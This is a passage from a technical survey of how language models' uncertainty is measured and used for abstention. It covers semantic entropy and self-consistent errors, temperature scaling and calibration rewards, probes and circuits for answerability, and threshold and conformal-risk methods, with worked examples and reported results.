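A semantic entropy of 0 means only that all ten samples had the same meaning. If they all give the same wrong birthday, the entropy is as low as if they had all given the right one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to "confabulations", errors that change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats, for example because it learned a common misconception.

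Ten samples can also agree by chance. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 35% of cases (0.9^10).

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 random samples all meant the same thing. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A test of agreement between samples therefore misses a greater share of the errors that remain in larger models.

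The researchers then measured how well each estimate separated right answers from each kind of error. The table shows each estimate's AUROC, averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

| Estimate | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |

The last figure follows almost automatically from the definition, because a repeated error has an entropy of about 0 and no right answer can score lower. The other two rows are more informative because those estimates don't measure agreement, yet they also did worse on repeated errors. P(True) held up best. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states did better than all three, although they also lost accuracy on repeated errors.

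The count of repeated errors depends on the sampling temperature T, the number by which the software divides the logits before applying softmax. Tan and colleagues used T = 0.5, and values below 1 make likely answers more likely. If the three birthdays above were single tokens with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 would change these to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and the entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.85. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as self-consistent might therefore vary at a temperature of 1.

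Ding found many repeated errors at that higher temperature. In his study, 53 students each sampled 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. GPT-4.1 mini was also slightly more accurate overall, so the larger model's greater agreement did not reflect greater knowledge.

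The 48% comes from testing a model that is now several generations old on very hard questions, and Ding notes that a few of the official answers may be wrong. The students also wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. In a smaller rerun with recorded versions, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the mini model but was no more accurate.

Some of the agreement between repeated samples came from an answer's position among the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and the model favoured the same answer in every order on only 35% of questions. Reordering the options or rephrasing a question can therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling misses.

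Written reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match:

C = Σ_a n_a (n_a − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give answer a. If four of five wrong answers are identical, C is 12/20, or 0.6. For two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks, C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model. C also rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data when limited to problems the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase was not just because reasoning left only the hardest problems unsolved.

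Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. Users of the reasoning version will therefore see fewer errors, but comparing several answers is less likely to reveal any given error.

Checking with a different model may help, because models don't always repeat the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 67% of the time, compared with 31% expected by chance. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options, while Llama answered many of the questions in the other study correctly. Two models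 can also share a misconception that is common on the web, so their agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct.

Another test of consistency is to ask the same question on different days. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a "handful" of clear failures of consistency on the 22 questions the charity analysed. Full Fact also found that some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, or described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A consistency test would miss these mistakes if a chatbot repeated them every day.

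### Several right answers and unclear questions

A model's answers can also disagree when all of them are correct. In one of Goloburda and colleagues' questions, the model has to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. If it knows both and names each half the time, its semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, although every answer is right. If a model were asked to name a desert animal and gave ten correct answers equally often, its entropy would be 2.30, more than twice that of the birthday guess above.

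The estimates can be too low when the question is unclear. A model that always takes "the championship" to mean basketball may name the same team ten times, giving an entropy of 0, even though the user may have meant another sport.

To compare these cases, Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, another had several, and the third lacked a detail needed to answer it. People checked every question. For the third kind, only a request for clarification counted as right. The table shows how well four of the 16 estimates worked for deciding which answers to withhold. Scores are on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier and averaged over five models.

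| Estimate | One right answer | Several right answers | Unclear questions added | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 uncertainty estimates did worse when the questions weren't limited to those with a single right answer. Stated confidence fell from second place to last on questions with several right answers, though it fell much less for GPT-4.1 than for the largest Llama model. The models almost never asked for clarification. Across all three types of question, semantic entropy was barely better than the probability of a whole answer, which takes far less compute. The study didn't include reasoning models, which may handle unclear questions differently.

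Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain this pattern theoretically. If a question has only one right answer, spread in the model's answers must come from the model's lack of knowledge. If it has several, even a perfect model's answers would be spread out, so the amount of spread no longer shows how much the model doesn't know.

One remedy is to measure ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* estimates it by generating plausible readings of a question, without generating any answers. This took less computation than comparing answers and detected ambiguous questions better. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about ambiguity to the usual uncertainty scores improved error prediction, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on trivia questions. Those results cover only English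 text.

### Corrections fitted afterwards

Even an estimate that ranks answers well may give the wrong probabilities. The one-parameter correction that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling, adjusts them after training by dividing the logits by a temperature T, as in sampling:

p(label k | x) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on held-out examples with known answers. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.67 to 0.51 at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change which label is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

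A correction that works on one distribution can fail on another because answers with the same logit can be right at different rates. Suppose a model's P(True) logit difference is 2, which gives a confidence of 88%, but such answers are right 70% of the time on the held-out questions. A T of about 2.4 lowers the confidence to 70%. If such answers are right only 40% of the time on a new set of questions, the corrected confidence is 30 points too high. No positive T would fix this, because σ(2/T) would always be above 0.5.

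Temperature scaling can also make a model more confident in its wrong predictions. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so they made the models more confident. On the new X-rays, calibration error did not consistently improve, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings.

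Language models show similar problems. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested Mistral-7B on unfamiliar data and found that temperature scaling removed only part of the model's overconfidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested corrections that learn from agreement between a model's samples, without labelled answers. One version, built on token probabilities, had a low calibration error on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when the type of maths problem changed.

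Terven and colleagues tested a more flexible correction, σ(αz + β), where z is the P(True) logit difference. Because β can shift every score up or down, this correction can lower a confidence below 50%. For Qwen3-14B, they fitted α and β on 500 TriviaQA questions and released an answer only if its corrected probability exceeded 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. With this filter, the model answered 20.2% of new TriviaQA questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. With a separately trained scorer and the same kind of correction, it answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong.

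They then applied both to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, without refitting anything. They scored the results by a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule for confidence targets, under which abstaining earns 0 points. The trained scorer again did better than the filter, but both averaged less than 0, so a system that never answered would have scored higher. At one or both thresholds, the released answers must have been right less often than the threshold required. Some of the shortfall may be due to the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer.

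### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of correcting confidence afterwards, developers can train a model to state it accurately. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which takes no account of confidence. Damani and colleagues had the model also state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and subtracted a squared-error penalty:

R = a − (q − a)²

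where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty depends on the stated confidence q only through the term (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so it is smallest when q = p. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model states 30% and 0.57 if it states 90%. A penalty whose expected value is smallest when the model states the true probability is called a proper scoring rule.

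When q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the most probable answer is always the best choice. The model gains nothing by giving a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0, even though that incurs no penalty. This isn't true of every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give the certainly wrong answer, for a reward of 0.

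The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs to read. They removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, so that the amount of missing information would vary. They then tested the model on six other question sets, including trivia, maths and science. "Classifier" in the table is a second language model trained to predict whether the ordinary reasoning model's answers were right.

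| Training | HotpotQA accuracy, % | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets accuracy, % | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

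On HotpotQA, the calibration reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, which the model had not trained on, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. That still leaves a typical gap of about 21 points between confidence and accuracy, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error often remains high on unfamiliar tasks. The AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets, so the model's confidence ranked its answers about as well on unfamiliar tasks as on the one it had trained for, even though the confidence values themselves were less accurate.

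When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, the calibration reward's advantage over a separate classifier was less clear. Both had a calibration error of 0.10 on maths, and the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On other subjects, the calibration reward had a lower calibration error, 0.25 against 0.33.

Having the trained model analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number also improved calibration, but less than the reward did. Without the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Prompting the ordinary reasoning model to write the same kind of analysis lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

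*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward based on the entropy of the model's answers instead of on whether each answer is right. Entropy is a finer measure of doubt than a right-or-wrong label, but entropy alone is equally low whether the model always repeats a right answer or a wrong one.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the stated confidences were consistent with each other. They sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence given to each different answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. After training with the calibration reward, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions. For example, a model might give one birthday with 80% confidence in one sample and a different birthday with 70% in the next. Someone who asked only once would not notice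 the contradiction.

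## Signals of ignorance inside the model

A model that invents a birthday may have no internal signal that distinguishes people whose birthdays it has learned from everyone else, which would be a failure of knowledge. Or its activations may differ between the two groups, but it answers anyway. That would be a failure of control, which developers might fix by making better use of the existing signal. Uncertainty estimates based on outputs can't easily distinguish these two failures, so researchers have also examined the activations.

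### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden activations as its input. Researchers run the model on questions with known labels, such as "answerable" and "unanswerable", and record the activations h at one layer and one token. They then fit

P(unanswerable | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. The language model itself does not change.

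Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used an even simpler method. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones to get a direction v. They then scored each new question by how far its activations lie along v. If the answerable average were (1, 1) and the unanswerable average (1, 3), v would be (0, 2), and only the second activation would affect the score.

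The tests used two open models and questions about a supplied passage. With Llama 3 8B, the direction detected 83.6% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset it was derived from, and an ordinary probe detected 87%. On unfamiliar datasets, the probe's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%. The best threshold for the direction still varied between datasets.

A probe can succeed by detecting something other than the property it was designed to detect. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses labelled for hallucinations. One of its three tasks supplies data in JSON format. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to that task, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two. A rule that flagged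 every response to the JSON task and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of a leading detector based on internal signals. A probe could identify the JSON format perfectly, so a hallucination probe trained on all three tasks might mostly be detecting the format.

A probe can also detect hallucinations without using the generating model's information about itself. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did this from the activations of a second model that was given only the text, so the probe must have relied on the text and on what the second model had learned.

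Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing its activations and observing the output. When Lavi and colleagues added enough of v, the models abstained in 96% of cases. When they removed v, the models tended to answer even if the passage lacked the information. Adding v shows that it can cause abstention, but removing it gives better evidence that the models normally rely on it, because adding a large amount might have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

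### Familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of open models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders and found features that were active almost only on known names and others active almost only on unknown ones. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men" both activated an unknown-name feature.

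Strengthening that feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question about unknown names and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a fuller mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's activations with 30 million features, many of them interpretable, and traced which features strengthened or suppressed others on a given prompt. They then tested their account by changing features in the original model.

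Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologised and declined to answer. They found that the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which makes declining the default, and that an unfamiliar name strengthens these features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

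The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the known-entity and known-answer features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, Haiku declined that question too.

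The Karpathy error doesn't clearly belong to either kind of failure. The control mechanism worked as usual, but it relied on familiarity with a name, which doesn't reliably show whether the model has learned a particular fact. This may also be why a model invented three birthdays for Kalai, since it could have seen his name in many research papers without learning when he was born.

Lindsey and colleagues present these as case studies, and say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some interventions failed. For example, activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. Most of the interesting effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The account is probably right in what it covers, but it is incomplete.

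### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that tip it towards answering or abstaining. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated all others as the beginning of an answer. Just before the model writes anything, they computed the margin

Δ(x) = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

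If those logits are 12 and 9, the margin is 3, which favours answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no known answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue lack one of the several documents needed to work out the answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Because the margin is computed from the final activations, they must contain information related to answerability. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

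The 27% doesn't by itself show that the models fail to act on the information they have, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the problem is control rather than knowledge. Their full results show the opposite error about as often. Averaged over the ten models, the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions, and five of the models made this error more often than the other. An imperfect signal would produce errors in both directions wherever the threshold was.

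#### Finding the components

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. All of them add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of contributions:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ_k v_k(x)

where v_k is the contribution of component k and κ collects the remaining terms. To find which components matter, the researchers multiplied each candidate's output by an adjustable gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), and left the model's weights unchanged. They fitted the gates in stages:

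1. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, they added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open count as commitment-promoting.
3. From the same starting point, they instead added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed count as abstention-promoting.

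Components whose gates simply followed the pressure make little difference. The remaining components form the circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). The circuit's contributions alone had the same sign as the full margin in 88.4% of cases.

Components that promote commitment to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. On questions where the model wrongly leaned towards answering, the margin in favour of answering kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers. On unanswerable questions where the model rightly abstained, the margin fell sharply after about 80%. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that the signal to abstain arrives late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier build-up.

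The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading, because the procedure sorts components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. In an example from the paper's appendix, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The component favours answering in both cases, but the procedure classes it as abstention-promoting because closing its gate helps the margin separate the two kinds of question.

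Removing the commitment-promoting components changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining, the opposite of what their name suggests. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.069 for removing randomly chosen components and 0.03 for removing the abstention-promoting group. The commitment-promoting components therefore seem to carry much of the information about answerability.

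Moderately amplifying either group mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components cut wrongful answering from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions but raised wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. A developer could get a similar tradeoff by moving the threshold.

#### A policy trained on the circuit

The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict answerability from the circuit's separate contributions. On held-out questions, it made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than using the sign of the margin. A network of the same size trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered. HaMI, an existing detector that uses the full activations, averaged 79.2%.

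Most of the gain came from questions the models could answer, where wrongful abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Because half the questions were unanswerable, the published accuracy implies that wrongful answering fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. At that threshold, the policy would make a model much more useful but would prevent only about one in six of its unsupported answers. A stricter threshold would prevent more of them but would also increase wrongful abstention.

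### Reasoning models on unsolvable problems

Reasoning models provide stronger evidence for a failure of control, because their written reasoning often identifies the flaw in a question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on maths problems from SUM, a dataset of competition problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key condition. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information.

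The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. Other times they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, in some cases after writing that information was missing. Only the invented details are silent failures, since the repeated reasoning produces no answer.

To test whether the models had recognised the problem while reasoning, the researchers interrupted them at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model correctly abstained at least once. Models, especially larger ones, also did so in a notable share of the cases that ended in an invented answer. The models could often explain the flaw too, but the prompt for this asked why the question was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

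Probes trained on activations recorded during reasoning separated solvable from unsolvable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, mostly exceeding 80% accuracy by the end. Some of this accuracy may come from the reasoning text, because once a model has written that an operation is undefined, a probe can pick that up without any hidden signal.

Liu and colleagues then used the probe to monitor the reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable. The table gives percentages on SUM.

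| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, after | Solvable problems right, before | Solvable problems right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The models abstained much more often while solving only slightly fewer problems, which is hard to explain if they had no usable information about which problems were solvable. For this kind of question, the failure is well described as one of control, in which a model has the information but doesn't act on it. This description also fits the AbstentionBench finding that some models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

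### Whether the signals transfer

All these benchmarks contain questions that can be recognized as unanswerable from their text or documents, and some contain even easier clues. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) examined KUQ and a similar set, SelfAware. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to a language model, separated answerable from unanswerable questions in each set with an AUROC of 0.94. When trained on one set and tested on the other, it reached about 0.9. Both sets take their answerable questions from trivia collections and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the two groups differ in style.

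This weakens one of the tests of the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Nguyen and colleagues applied their policy to SelfAware and HotpotQA without retraining it, and it beat the margin for every model, by 6.9 points on average. But they had trained the policy on KUQ, which shares SelfAware's difference in style, and on MuSiQue, which, like HotpotQA, requires several documents.

Word counts can't fully explain how probes detect unanswerable questions. SUM and MuSiQue pair each answerable question with a nearly identical unanswerable version, and probes on six open models did well on both datasets, while the word-counting classifier failed. Kamiński and colleagues also found that probes transferred between datasets with the same kind of missing information, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of maths problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of questions about passages.

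Probes did not transfer reliably between different kinds of unanswerable questions. Those trained on SelfAware's unknowable questions scored 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, near chance. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They therefore leave open whether models represent the two kinds of unanswerability separately.

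Probes trained on single questions also failed in conversations where the user supplied the details of a task one message at a time. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, the probes indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information. Probes trained on conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but a word-counting classifier did just as well.

Dubanowska and colleagues found even worse transfer for probes that detect hallucinations in finished responses. Those trained on RAGTruth scored close to 0.5 on a different question-answering set. Broader training may help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statement but failed to detect sycophantic answers, which flatter the user at the expense of the truth. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, but required labelled examples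 of each.

### Facts the model half knows

Wrong answers to ordinary factual questions are harder to predict, because nothing in the question shows that the model will get it wrong. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such errors from their claims. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma, related to uncertainty, that predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance but far below the near-perfect scores on some answerability benchmarks.

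Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that the strength of the signal depends on where the wrong answer comes from. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly answer "Chicago" because it has learned a strong link between Obama and that city. If asked about Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing, it might answer "Portland", which has no particular link to her.

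To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the attention heads from using the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, and the table gives the AUROC.

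| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The activations seem to show mainly whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the recalled information is correct. Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the errors, because they counted an error as associated if it relied on the subject's name as heavily as correct answers do. But they did not use the activations at the name and at the last token for sorting, and those showed the same overlap with correct answers.

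Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but they were about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, and about 29% on the most popular. People's questions are probably about popular subjects more often than the questions in this dataset are, so associated errors may be more common in actual use.

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could teach a model to abstain based on these signals. They trained Llama on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, paired with refusals, and 1,000 that it had answered correctly, with the answers left unchanged. Llama then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it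 still declined only 33% of questions that had led to such errors.

The claim that silent failures are failures of control therefore holds best when the model has learned almost nothing about the subject or when the question has a recognisable gap. When a model has learned a strong but wrong association, its activations contain little signal that could trigger abstention. Detecting the error then requires outside evidence, such as a document that gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu.

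## Rules and training for abstention

Developers can make a system abstain by adding a rule to an unchanged model, such as answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold. They can also train the model itself to abstain.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose a developer has 500 questions with known answers and a model with a well-calibrated confidence score. If the model answers every question, it gets 330 right. The table shows how the results change as the confidence threshold for answering rises. The last three columns give the net score when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, 3 or 9 points.

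| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 330 | 170 | 160 | −180 | −1,200 |
| 0.50 | 370 | 291 | 79 | 212 | 54 | −420 |
| 0.65 | 300 | 251 | 49 | 202 | 104 | −190 |
| 0.75 | 220 | 196 | 24 | 172 | 124 | −20 |
| 0.90 | 120 | 114 | 6 | 108 | 96 | 60 |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 removes 18 wrong answers and 82 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much harm as a right answer does good. The best threshold in the table is 0.50 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 0.75 when it is 3 and 0.90 when it is 9. These pairs match the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose.

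Terven and colleagues use an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and τ is the threshold. The average score per question is then

U = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

so answering beats permanent abstention only if the answers given are right more often than τ.

### Conformal risk control

Instead of putting a price on errors, a developer may want to limit them, for example by allowing wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. In the table, a threshold of 0.65 leaves 49 wrong answers to 500 questions, or 9.8%. But a threshold that just meets the limit on those 500 questions may exceed it on later ones. Conformal risk control adds a small margin for this. If W(λ) is the number of wrong answers at threshold λ, n the number of calibration questions and α the limit, it chooses the lowest λ for which

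(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 questions and a limit of 10%, W(λ) + 1 can be at most 50.1, so the threshold can leave at most 49 wrong answers.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the next question as a wrong answer, which is enough to keep the chance of a wrong answer on it below 10%. Someone who knew the answers to all 501 questions, the original 500 plus the next one, could choose the lowest threshold that leaves at most 50 wrong. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 501, its chance of being one of the wrong ones is then at most 50/501, just under 10%. The developer's threshold is at least as strict, because it leaves at most 49 wrong among the first 500 and therefore at most 50 among the 501. A stricter threshold can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but never the reverse, so the limit also holds for the developer's threshold.

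The argument works for any model and any score, though a poor score makes the system abstain more. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Google's Gemini Pro. Their main score was how many of ten extra samples agreed with the model's default answer, as judged by the same model. On puzzles about people's daily schedules, with an error limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11.2% of questions and got 6.5% wrong. With the log-probability of the answer as the score, it abstained on 21.9% and got 8.4% wrong. The two scores did about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

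The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. In the example above, 49 wrong answers are 9.8% of the 500 questions but 16.3% of the 300 answers given, and the second figure matters more to someone who has received an answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims to limit the error rate among the answers given, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does for classifiers.

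The 10% limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Stricter versions keep the error rate under the limit for, say, 95% of possible calibration sets. With 500 calibration questions, they would allow about 38 wrong answers instead of 49.

The guarantee also covers only the answers that the grader marks as wrong. For the schedule puzzles, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the language model as the grader and found 4 mistakes in 100 gradings they checked by hand. They estimate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured, enough to exceed the 10% limit in both results above.

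### When the questions change

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the next question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee fails on the kind of input for which a developer would most want one. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.65 the system gives wrong answers to 5% of familiar questions and 25% of unfamiliar ones. If 24% of the calibration questions are unfamiliar, the overall error rate is 9.8%. If users later ask unfamiliar questions 60% of the time, the error rate rises to 17%, and nothing in the system's output reveals the change.

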